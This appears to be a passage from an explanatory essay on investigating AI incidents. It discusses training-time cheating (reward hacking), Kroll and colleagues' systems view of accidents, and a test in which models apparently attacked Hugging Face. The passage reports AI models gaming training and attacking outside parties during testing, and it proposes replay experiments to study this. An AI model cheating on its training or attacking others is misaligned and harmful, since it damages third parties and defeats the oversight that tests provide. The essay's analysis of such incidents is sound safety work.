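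Lessons about training may transfer better than lessons about a finished model. Anthropic's researchers reduced wider misbehaviour by telling a model that cheating was acceptable during its training. Other developers can try the same method, but they would need to check that it works with different data and in larger models. Lessons about a model's surroundings are the most likely to last. For example, cutting a test machine off from the internet protects outsiders from any model that can't get around the barrier.

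### Causes outside the model

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI researchers concentrate too much on models and too little on the organisations and systems around them. Safety engineers have long known that an accident can happen when every component works as designed, so making each component more reliable would not necessarily prevent it. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators at Chernobyl found no single failed component, and that the disaster came from the interaction of the reactor's design, the operators' actions and an engineering culture that allowed unsafe practices.

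Kroll and colleagues say AI companies make a similar mistake when they treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety. A model might refuse harmful requests in a test and still cause harm when a company connects it to other tools or rushes a release. They list other organisational causes, such as managers who discourage bad news and companies that blame users for design failures. They also note that software tools record every change to the code, but people often don't record the reasons. An investigator could therefore find the exact line that changed without learning who accepted the risk.

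The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well, because no single condition, such as the impossible tasks or the shared message board, fully explains it. But METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards, so the investigators could not examine some of the causes that Kroll and colleagues consider most important.

The model still matters, since different models behaved very differently in the same replays. Kroll and colleagues also reject concern about disasters from hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts from the systems that cause harm now. Yet their view that organisations can reduce the risk of accidents but never eliminate it gives some support to Yudkowsky. If failure is always possible in a complex system, people have more reason to avoid building one whose failure they couldn't survive.

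For current AI systems, investigators could test the roles of the model and its surroundings in the same experiment. They could repeat the Hugging Face exercise in a sealed simulation, first with solvable tasks and then with the message boards blocked, and run each version with several models. If fixing the tasks stopped every model from attacking, OpenAI would need to change how it designs tests. If one model kept attacking in every version, the company would need to examine that model's training as well.
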